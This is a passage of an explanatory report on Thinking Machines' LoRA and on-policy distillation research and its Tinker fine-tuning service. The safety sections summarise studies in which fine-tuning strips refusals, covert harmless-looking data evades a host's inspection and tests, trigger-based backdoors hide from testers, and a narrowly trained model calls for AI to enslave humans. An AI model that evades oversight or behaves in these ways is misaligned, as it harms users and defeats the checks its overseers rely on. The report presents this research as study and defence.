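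The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, partly because LoRA's formula divides *BA* by the rank, *r*. *BA* is a sum of *r* rank-1 pieces, and the first training step is expected to change each piece by the same amount. Dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change to the model is the same at every rank.

Schulman had no explanation for the factor of ten. He tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and the α of 32 he used throughout.

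*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) suggests that the ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to full fine-tuning's depends on how LoRA is set up. In its theory, the best rate for full fine-tuning is inversely proportional to the model's width. In the setup Schulman used, LoRA's best rate is inversely proportional to only the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width should double the ratio. If *B* starts with random numbers and *A* with zeros, and the multiplier in front of *BA* is 1, LoRA's best rate should scale with width just as full fine-tuning's does. In the paper's experiments with this setup, the two methods' best rates were about equal on most models. The theory describes very wide models with high ranks, so its predictions are less exact for small adapters.

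At low rank, LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. For a square matrix with *N* rows and columns, full fine-tuning needs about *N*² multiplications to compute the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and *N*² to work out how to change the weights. LoRA skips the last of these and adds about 6*NR* multiplications for an adapter of rank *R*. Its share of the multiplications in full fine-tuning is therefore (2*N*² + 6*NR*)/(3*N*²), which is 68% at rank 32 and 79% at rank 256 when *N* = 4,096.

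This count leaves out the attention operation itself, and fewer multiplications do not always make a run faster. In an RL test, Chen and colleagues found that the two methods took about the same time per step, although full fine-tuning used more than twice as much memory. For many users, then, the main benefit is that they can train on fewer or cheaper processors.

### Later tests of the supervised result

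A small independent project, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples. Full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA both reached a test loss of 1.8457, and LoRA's best learning rate was exactly ten times that of full fine-tuning. Rank-1 LoRA came close at 1.8489. Attention-only adapters again did worst. Unlike Schulman, mlsquare found a slight benefit from adapting the attention and MLP layers together, but the training curves were too noisy for such a small difference to mean much.

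Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, ran a much larger test. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four customer datasets of 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA still achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, but a rank of 32 did almost as well. This suggests that LoRA is slightly but consistently worse where Schulman had reported equality, though few users would notice the difference.

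O'Neill and colleagues also found a different ratio of learning rates from Schulman's. LoRA's best rate was about 0.001 at every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Experimental design may explain some of the difference. Baseten tried rates about a factor of three apart, so its ratio is approximate. It also lowered the rate gradually during each run, while Schulman kept it constant. When Baseten kept the rate constant at 0.001, LoRA's results got worse in all six comparisons, so a constant schedule probably favours a lower rate.

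*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a much larger gap between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B learned to follow multi-step procedures from example conversations, and another model graded the results. On insurance claims, the average score for task success was 2.10 with a rank-128 adapter and 4.47 with full fine-tuning. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 barely narrowed the overall gap.

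Limited adapter capacity probably doesn't explain the gap, since the insurance dataset had only 2,700 conversations and a rank-128 adapter covering all layers of such a model has hundreds of millions of parameters. An unsuitable learning rate could explain it, and so could the difference in what the studies measured. A customer-service conversation can fail at one wrong step even if the model predicts nearly every token well, so a nearly equal loss doesn't show that LoRA will do as well on a long procedure.

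### Why reinforcement learning needs so few parameters

The post's most surprising result concerns RL. Schulman's team used a policy gradient method, which compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average. If 8 of 32 attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

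Schulman argued that RL can teach a model very little per attempt. In supervised training, every token in an example answer carries information about what the model should produce. In RL, the model wrote the tokens itself, so the only new information is the score at the end. The training step multiplies the advantage by a direction computed from the model and its attempt, without using the score, so the step cannot contain more information about the task's reward than the advantage does. When an answer is scored only as right or wrong, the advantage carries about 1 bit, however long the attempt. If every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing.

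The team trained on about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times as many. Schulman made the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained with RL on 5.3 million attempts, and predicted that LoRA could reproduce its results, but he did not test this.

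The argument applies to policy gradient methods, and other kinds of RL might extract more information from each attempt. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs on memorising a random number, where learning from right-or-wrong feedback took far more attempts than learning from the answer, as the theory predicts. But even if a rank-1 adapter has room for the information, it may not be able to make the right change to the model, and testing whether it can required training real models.

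Schulman's team first trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They chose Llama over Qwen because Alibaba had pretrained Qwen on data that improves its math skills, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. At every rank, including rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs, and did so over a wider range of learning rates.

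They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. Models trained with adapters of different sizes and with full fine-tuning again progressed almost identically, and their results were almost identical on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both methods, the models began to write longer reasoning in which they checked their work and backtracked. The team capped attempts at 8,192 tokens to save time, so the experiment does not cover very long reasoning.

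### Later tests of the reinforcement learning result

The finding held up in two small replications. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its open-source training library, reports that a rank-1 adapter matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model, while using much less memory. mlsquare also found that rank 1 was enough, in runs of only 50 steps. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter trained with a newer method reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME problems.

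*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta, 2026) went much further, with adapters in which a few trainable numbers, shared between layers, control fixed matrices. Using RL to train just 13 of these numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The RL run made about 90,000 attempts, so it could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could hold only 208. Most of the improvement evidently required far less information than Schulman's limit allows.

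Such a small change probably does not teach the model mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggested that the model already has the knowledge and needs only to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. The results varied by model. Llama reached 85% with about 500 trained parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 parameters gave a general Qwen model 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, but a version specialised in mathematics got only about 29%. All the tasks were mathematical, so it is unknown whether tiny adapters work as well in other fields.

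In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) disagreed with Schulman. They compared more than 12 methods on models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 40.5% before RL, 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA and 44.9% with full fine-tuning. DoRA, a variant that separates the size of each weight change from its direction, scored highest at 46.6%. They concluded that rank-1 adapters severely limit what a model can learn.

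The main comparison by Yin and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, although Schulman had found that LoRA and full fine-tuning need rates about ten times apart. It isn't clear which method this hurt. Hugging Face had used that same rate for LoRA and a tenth of it for full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues reported that tests with other rates and ranks supported their conclusions. The starting models may also matter. Rank 1 may be enough to bring out reasoning that a base model can nearly do, but too little to improve a model that has already had that training.

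*The Path Not Taken* (2025) suggests why low-rank adapters can work for RL. It reports that RL changes a weight matrix mostly outside its principal directions, those in which the matrix has its strongest effect. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from those directions, brought no clear gain and often collapsed at high learning rates. In tests by Yin and colleagues, PiSSA's average accuracy fell to 0.2%. Schulman had listed PiSSA's performance as an open question, which these results largely answer for RL.

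### Modular Manifolds

The lab's other post from late September, *Modular Manifolds* by Jeremy Bernstein (26 September), proposes a way to keep training stable. When weights grow or shrink during training, it becomes hard to predict how much a given learning rate will change the model. Bernstein proposed restricting each weight matrix to a manifold, a curved surface within the space of all possible matrices. He used the Stiefel manifold, which contains the matrices that satisfy *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix doesn't change the vector's length. His algorithm, manifold Muon, finds the best step of a given size along the surface, takes it, and then moves the weights back onto the surface to correct for its curve. A further rule sets each layer's learning rate according to how strongly changes in that layer can affect the network's output,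 but Bernstein reported no experiment on this rule. He tested manifold Muon only on a small image-classification network, in runs of under a minute. It was more accurate than AdamW, a standard training algorithm, but took longer per step. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* later applied manifold Muon to pretraining GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The best arrangement used the Stiefel constraint for attention layers and another constraint for MLP layers, while two other arrangements made training diverge.

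### Who benefits from cheaper fine-tuning

Schulman wrote that the lab was interested in LoRA because it wanted to make fine-tuning widely accessible. None of the experiments in his post measured refusals or any other safety behaviour, and LoRA's effect on safety depends on who uses it and for what.

Safety researchers often need to fine-tune many versions of a model. To check whether a test detects deception, for example, they might train some models to deceive and others not to, then repeat the experiment with different data. With LoRA, a university group can do this on hardware without enough memory for full fine-tuning, and store the results as small files. But even when LoRA and full fine-tuning reach a similar loss, they may change the model's internals differently. Biderman and colleagues measured a difference in rank between the two, which is a reason to check whether findings from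 LoRA-trained models also hold for fully fine-tuned ones.

Someone who wants to train away a model's refusals gets the same savings. They need either the weights or access to a fine-tuning service, which can inspect the training data. One person can also train an adapter and share it as a file of a few megabytes with anyone who has the same model.

This danger existed before the post, since LoRA had been public for four years and free software already supported it. The post added better settings and evidence that LoRA loses little quality. That evidence probably matters more to a researcher who needs LoRA to match full fine-tuning than to someone who only wants a model to stop refusing, since a crude result may be enough for that. Among misusers, it would matter more to those trying to teach a model a difficult new skill, particularly through RL, where Schulman's results suggest that a very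 small adapter can be enough.

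## Tinker: fine-tuning as a hosted service (from October 2025)

Tinker, the first product from Thinking Machines, is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models on the lab's computers. It opened as a free private beta on 1 October 2025, two days after the LoRA post (Crouse, *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product*, 2025). For its first nine months, Tinker offered only other companies' models, so the lab's pledge to prevent misuse of its own released models did not apply to the service until July 2026, when the lab added its model Inkling.

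### What the customer does and what the lab does

Some fine-tuning services take a customer's data and hand back a trained model. Tinker's customers keep control of the training itself. They write a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the program sends instructions to the lab's servers. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service's documentation, lists four main functions:

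- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the trainable weights.
- `sample` generates text from the model.
- `save_state` stores the weights and the optimiser's running averages, so that training can resume later.

The lab spreads each training job over many GPUs, and if one fails, it restores the job on others and retries. To move from a small model to a very large one, the customer changes the model's name in the program.

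Tinker offers only LoRA, partly because LoRA lets customers share machines. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that the lab assigns each job to a group of machines that work in lockstep. In each cycle, the group may train several adapters on one shared base model, often for different customers.

In reinforcement learning, the customer's program sends prompts, and the lab's machines generate the model's attempts. The customer's code then scores the attempts and returns them for training. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, each training example contains the tokens and whatever numbers the loss needs, such as advantages. The lab therefore receives the text and the scores, but not necessarily the scoring code.

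### A small training job

The documentation's introductory example, in Thinking Machines' *Training and Sampling*, shows how to train a model to translate English into Pig Latin, a children's word game in which "banana" becomes "anana-bay". The customer first chooses a base model and asks Tinker to create a new adapter for it.

Next, the customer's program converts example translations into tokens and gives each token a weight. University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, which uses the same task, explains that tokens in the prompt get a weight of 0 and tokens in the answer get a weight of 1. The model sees the English phrase but learns only from its errors on the Pig Latin. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct token *i* and *w*ᵢ is that token's weight, the average loss is

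−Σ *w*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose the answer has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30, 0.22 and 1.39, so the average is 1.15. The program calls `forward_backward`, which computes the gradients without changing the weights, and then `optim_step`, which uses the gradients to update the weights. Thinking Machines' sample code uses a learning rate of 0.0001. The program repeats the two calls and prints the loss. If the model eventually gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the average loss falls to 0.11.

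Finally, the program saves the adapter under a name and prompts the trained model to translate a phrase. The training loss may fall only because the model has memorised the examples, so the customer should test it on new phrases.

Tinker charges by the token, with separate prices for reading prompts, generating text and training. In autumn 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed training for Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens. Training on 1,000 examples of 50 tokens each, with each example used ten times, would process 500,000 tokens and cost 22 cents.

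Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate the attempts it trains on. The lab's MATH experiment used up to 320,000 attempts. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, a run of that size on Qwen3-8B would cost about $190 to generate the attempts and $140 to train on them.

### From private beta to first anniversary

Tinker launched with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama series, and the lab admitted users from a waitlist. Thinking Machines wrote at launch that the service's users already included groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, as well as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

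Nearly a month after the launch, Thinking Machines announced grants for teaching and research. University classes could get $250 in credits per student, enough for more than 500 million training tokens at the later Qwen3-8B price. Research grants started at $5,000. The lab named three early recipients: a Stanford class on personalised language models, a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning and a Stanford chemistry laboratory. None was a safety project. The lab published terms for a separate safety research grant programme in August 2026.

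In November 2025 Thinking Machines invited users to submit projects for its blog. One project it suggested was a version of the Tinker interface that people could run on their own machines, which would make customers less dependent on the lab.

Thinking Machines ended the waitlist on 12 December 2025 and opened sign-up to everyone. The same day, it added image input and Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also added an OpenAI-compatible interface that let customers connect other software to a model that was still training.

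Tinker's selection of models changed quickly. In June 2026 the lab retired the last of its Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which it had used in its own LoRA experiments. Customers cannot train or run retired models on Tinker, so researchers who want to repeat exactly an experiment that used one must do so elsewhere. By late 2026 Tinker offered models from Nvidia, OpenAI, DeepSeek and other developers. The largest, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 2.8 trillion parameters and cost $32 per million training tokens.

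In *Tinker Model Pricing*, written for the cloud company Beam, Huynh (2026) reported that Tinker's price for training Qwen3-8B would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 on 17 July. He estimated that Tinker cost two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly for small models, but found it cheap for occasional experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models. Beam sells computing power, so it has an interest in the comparison. The lab later announced price cuts, which it attributed to more efficient training.

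*One Year of Tinker*, published on 15 October 2026, reported that Thinking Machines had added more than 20 models since launch and had moved to newer GPUs twice without interrupting the service. Tinker's first users had been researchers who wanted to avoid managing hardware, but demand from companies had since shifted the lab's attention to speed, security and running finished models.

The investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train a Qwen model to filter financial information. According to Thinking Machines' product page, the trained model was 84.66% accurate on six tasks, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Results like this explain why companies pay for fine-tuning, although a company can be expected to feature successes on its product page.

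### The documented safeguards

The lab describes in some detail how it handles customers' data and when it can cut off their access. It also reserves the right to monitor customers, but its terms and privacy notice do not explain how it uses that right.

The main document, Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 10 January, requires customers to give accurate account information and not be under US sanctions. It does not require them to prove their identity or explain what they plan to train. The lab could choose its users while Tinker had a waitlist, but gave up that control when it opened the service to everyone.

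The acceptable-use policy attached to the terms forbids illegal and fraudulent uses, malicious code, and anything that promotes hatred, violence or harm. It also forbids any use that the lab, "in our sole discretion", considers harmful or objectionable. This lets the lab act against almost any dangerous project but gives customers little idea of where the limits are. The policy does not mention biological weapons or training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

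The lab wrote much more specific rules for its own models. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (15 July 2026) applies to the weights the lab releases and to modified versions of them, on Tinker or elsewhere. It lists weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and water systems, and sexual material involving children, among many other uses.

The July policy also restricts removing a model's built-in protections, but the wording is ambiguous. It could forbid all such removal, or only removal meant to enable something else the policy prohibits. Under the first reading, a researcher who weakens a model's refusals to study them would break the rules. The restriction does not apply to customers who fine-tune a Qwen or DeepSeek model. They must instead follow the January terms and any conditions set by that model's developer.

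The lab claims "the right (but not the obligation)" to review customers' activity and content, by automated or manual means. This would cover training data, prompts and outputs. Thinking Machines' *Privacy Notice* (2026) adds that the lab may use personal information to prevent misuse and may pass it to the authorities. Neither document specifies whether the lab scans every job, what would trigger a manual review, or how quickly a reviewer would act.

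Outsiders would have difficulty testing whether the lab notices dangerous jobs, because the acceptable-use policy forbids benchmarking the service or bypassing its restrictions. A researcher who submitted harmless imitations of such jobs as a test could lose access.

The rules on data are clearer. Customers own what they upload, and the lab promises not to train on it or share it with others so they can improve their technology. The lab keeps the data only as long as necessary to provide the service and comply with the law. For personal data, it must follow the customer's documented instructions, and its staff have a duty of confidentiality. At the first anniversary, the lab also listed encryption, private network connections, and logs and access controls for customers' administrators.

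These measures protect customers and their data but do little to protect anyone else from what a customer trains. The lab's promise not to use customers' content to develop its technology may even make misuse harder to detect, because it apparently prevents the lab from training a misuse detector on the malicious datasets it finds.

The strongest written safeguard is the lab's power to revoke access. The lab can suspend an account immediately for a breach of the acceptable-use policy, a security risk or possible legal liability. It can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, by written notice. Customers normally have 30 days after leaving to download their material, but not if the lab removed them for a breach.

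### How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals because it changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. In an experiment by MIT researchers, featured on Tinker's product page, ordinary fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 63.2% but lowered its average score on six tests of earlier abilities from 65.5% to 56.0%. The researchers' method, in which the model learns from its own responses with help from expert examples, did better on the new task and kept the average at 65.4%.

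Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in the same way. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the company's main models. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, was enough to make the model comply with most of the harmful requests they tested. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less severely.

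Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The model seems to have learned something about the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

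A company could therefore damage a model's behaviour accidentally, and a person reading its training data might not notice. The two experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the size of the effect varies between models, so the figures don't predict the effect on a particular model on Tinker.

### How far a host's oversight reaches

Hosting gives the lab some ability to see what Tinker customers are doing and stop them, which is the usual argument for why a hosted service is safer than giving people the weights. Training data, the model's attempts and its outputs all pass through the lab's servers, and the lab stores every saved adapter.

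Reading the training data would catch the most obvious abuse, such as a dataset of answers to requests for weapons, but it would miss some less obvious abuse. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's service on data in which every example looked harmless. The resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the researchers found that inspecting the data, testing the finished model and filtering its inputs and outputs all failed to detect the problem. OpenAI kept the weights throughout, so hosting alone did not prevent the attack.

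A host can also test each trained model before the customer uses it widely, by giving it a fixed set of dangerous requests and comparing its refusals with the base model's. This would catch accidental damage that nobody could see in the data. At Tinker's prices, generating 500 replies of 500 tokens would cost about 15 cents for Qwen3-8B and $6.25 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, plus a little for reading the prompts. The lab's terms appear to allow such tests but don't commit the lab to running them. Determined attackers could still evade these tests. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong.

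Most of this oversight ends once a customer downloads the fine-tuned weights. Thinking Machines already offered downloads in its early documentation, and it promises on its product page that customers can access any checkpoint, or saved version, of their model. Since the base models are public, a customer can combine the small adapter with a copy of the base model and run it anywhere. The lab can then close the account and perhaps sue, but it can no longer see what the model produces or switch it off, so suspension works only if the lab detects the problem before the download.

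Downloading weights is also a normal part of using Tinker. The documentation suggests running trained models with another provider, and in late 2026 the lab's own service for running models without training them was still in beta and limited to its Inkling series. A company that wants to use a fine-tuned Qwen model in its products therefore has good reason to take the weights elsewhere. The lab could restrict downloads further, since its terms allow them only for weights it specifies and exclude its own models unless it agrees in writing. It later released a model in stages, offering access through Tinker before releasing the weights.

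How much Tinker adds to the danger of misuse depends on the model's size. If the lab turns someone away, that person can still fine-tune a small open-weight model on rented GPUs, possibly at a lower price. Tinker's screening matters more for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Few people can train these themselves, and Tinker removes most of the engineering work, so refusing a malicious customer might stop them.

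AI systems are also reducing the skill that fine-tuning requires. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (智东西, 2026) describes a demonstration by the lab in which its Inkling 2 Small model fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model largely by itself. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced the smaller model's prediction error on new data by about 15%.

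### Safety research that used Tinker

Safety researchers also need to change models' behaviour, and some used Tinker from the beginning. Redwood Research used it to train Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Thinking Machines mentioned the project in its launch post but gave no results.

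Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Stanford researchers, including Peter Hase, have reported a measured result for a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training. It rewards a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first model's answer would change if the question were different. For example, if a hint in the question swayed the answer, the second model should be able to tell from the reasoning that the answer would change without the hint.

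The researchers used Tinker to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in two rounds. On 800 new examples from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, monitoring accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.5%, so errors fell by almost half. The choice of questions can't explain a gain that large. But the researchers made only one training run, and other runs might have turned out differently. The test also doesn't show whether the method would help someone monitor a model on a long, multi-step task.

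Hase credited Tinker with letting the team work with models of a realistic size. A week after the launch, Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* had predicted that reinforcement learning experiments would become much easier and that more safety papers would include them on large models. One strong result and one project without published findings are too little to confirm the prediction.

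Redwood Research was also interested in Tinker's design because researchers can run many kinds of experiment through the four functions without direct access to the model. An AI company could use a similar system internally to reduce the number of people and AI agents with access to its most valuable models. That would make the weights harder to steal, provided the company left out Tinker's download feature.

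## Training a small model on its own attempts with a teacher's grades (October 2025)

Thinking Machines published its fourth research post, *On-Policy Distillation*, on 27 October 2025. In it, Kevin Lu and colleagues describe a way to train a student model on its own answers, with a teacher model grading every token. They found that this made a model better at mathematics with little compute and could restore abilities that a model had lost during fine-tuning. The second result could matter for safety, because fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, but they did not test refusals.

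### Imitation and trial and error

In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes out solutions and the student learns to imitate them through supervised training. The feedback is dense, because it covers every token, but the student practises only on text that the teacher would write. If it later makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation it never saw in training, and one error can lead to more. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a result from robotics-style imitation learning. If the learner's error rate on the expert's examples is ε, the performance gap between learner and expert over *T* steps can grow as fast as ε*T*², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the gap.

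In RL, the student trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, but it usually gets only one score per attempt, the limit Schulman had described in the LoRA post. In Lu's example, a student answers an arithmetic question with 21. The score shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the student did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic slip.

Lu compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each move the novice makes.

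### How the teacher grades a token

Lu's loss is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [log *p*(*x*) − log *q*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the student's probability for token *x*, *q*(*x*) is the teacher's, and both models have read the same preceding text. Suppose the student is working out 5 + 2 × 3 and is about to name its first step, with three candidate tokens:

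| Next token | Student | Teacher | Grade: log *q* − log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| "multiply" | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| "first" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The reverse KL is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.4. Lu's program estimates this sum by sampling instead of computing it in full. The student picks one token at random, according to its own probabilities, and receives that token's grade. Training then makes the token less likely if it was "add" and more likely if it was "multiply". Over many picks the average grade is about −0.4, the negative of the divergence, so raising the average grade brings the student closer to the teacher.

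The divergence is called "reverse" because the student's probabilities weight the sum. Forward KL weights it by the teacher's probabilities, as imitation does in effect. Forward KL trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL lets it settle on one approach that has a high probability under the teacher. However, the student can learn only from tokens it picks. If it gave "multiply" a probability of 0.0001, it would receive that positive grade about once in 10,000 tries. Lu therefore starts with supervised training, which makes the teacher's most likely tokens probable enough for the student to pick them.

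Each token's grade also ignores how that token affects the rest of the answer. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the training compared with minimising the divergence over whole answers, but makes it much less noisy. In the worst case, the variance of the updates grows with the square of the answer's length instead of the fourth power.

In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave the worst grades to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written.

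### The training loop

Lu built the method on Tinker's RL code. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and the program records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the answers and computes the probability it would have given to those same tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's log probability from the teacher's to get each token's grade.
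4. The program uses the grades as advantages in an ordinary RL update, and the updated student writes new answers.

The student generates text one token at a time, which is slow, but the teacher runs only once over each answer. The student can learn from unfinished answers, and the method needs no separate scoring model. Many RL programs already penalise a model for drifting from a reference model. Lu notes that adapting such a program to this method can take one line of code, which replaces the reference model with the teacher.

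### The mathematics experiments

The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet had post-training. Lu first trained it on 400,000 prompts with solutions by another Qwen model, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME problems. He then compared the cost of three ways to reach about 70%, in floating-point operations:

| Next stage of training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
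|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| RL | 68% | none | similar total cost to imitation |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Distillation took about 150 steps. It used a ninth as much compute as further imitation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them.

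Only the last row describes a run the lab carried out. Lu estimated the imitation result by extending a trend line, assuming progress would not stall. The RL score comes from the Qwen team's technical report, where RL took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6% and on-policy distillation took 1,800 to reach 74.4%. Lu was replicating that result in a simpler setup. According to a footnote, the teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model Lu used to calculate the compute. The table therefore overstates the teacher's compute, and the student learned from a model no larger than itself.

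A second experiment compared distillation with RL more directly. Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, while RL had needed 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. But Lu had to do the RL run first to produce the teacher. He suggests that RL spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, which distillation can then copy without repeating the search.

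Copying the teacher also needed very little data. In another test, Lu trained the student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and it came close to the teacher's score on the AIME.

### The company assistant

In his other main experiment, Lu tried to train an assistant that both knew the lab's internal documents and followed instructions. He started with Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions, and trained it on the documents. To protect its existing abilities, he added to the training data general chat prompts with answers generated by the original Qwen3-8B. He measured knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction-following with IF-eval, a standard test.

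| Model | Questions about documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

No mixture kept the original IF-eval score. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot some of its earlier training.

For the last row, Lu used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. The student regained four of the six points it had lost on IF-eval. Its knowledge score also rose by five points, perhaps because better instruction-following helped it use what it knew. Lu did not report trying to repair the documents-only model, which had fallen much further, so the experiment shows recovery only from mild damage.

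Lu proposed alternating between the two kinds of training, so that a model could learn new material and then recover its old behaviour. Training Qwen3-32B on its own earlier answers did not work, because its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. He suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update changes the model a little, and the fixed answers gradually stop matching what it would write.

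### Earlier work and later use

Lu credits several predecessors. The idea of having an expert correct a learner in situations the learner itself has reached comes from DAgger, a method for imitation learning. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applied it to language models. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77 to 800 million parameters, training on the students' own outputs improved summaries 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did, and arithmetic reasoning 1.9 times as much. MiniLLM, also from 2023, combined students' own outputs with reverse KL, and the Qwen team had used on-policy distillation at scale before Lu's post. The lab mainly contributed a simple public recipe, a partial replication and the experiment on lost behaviour.

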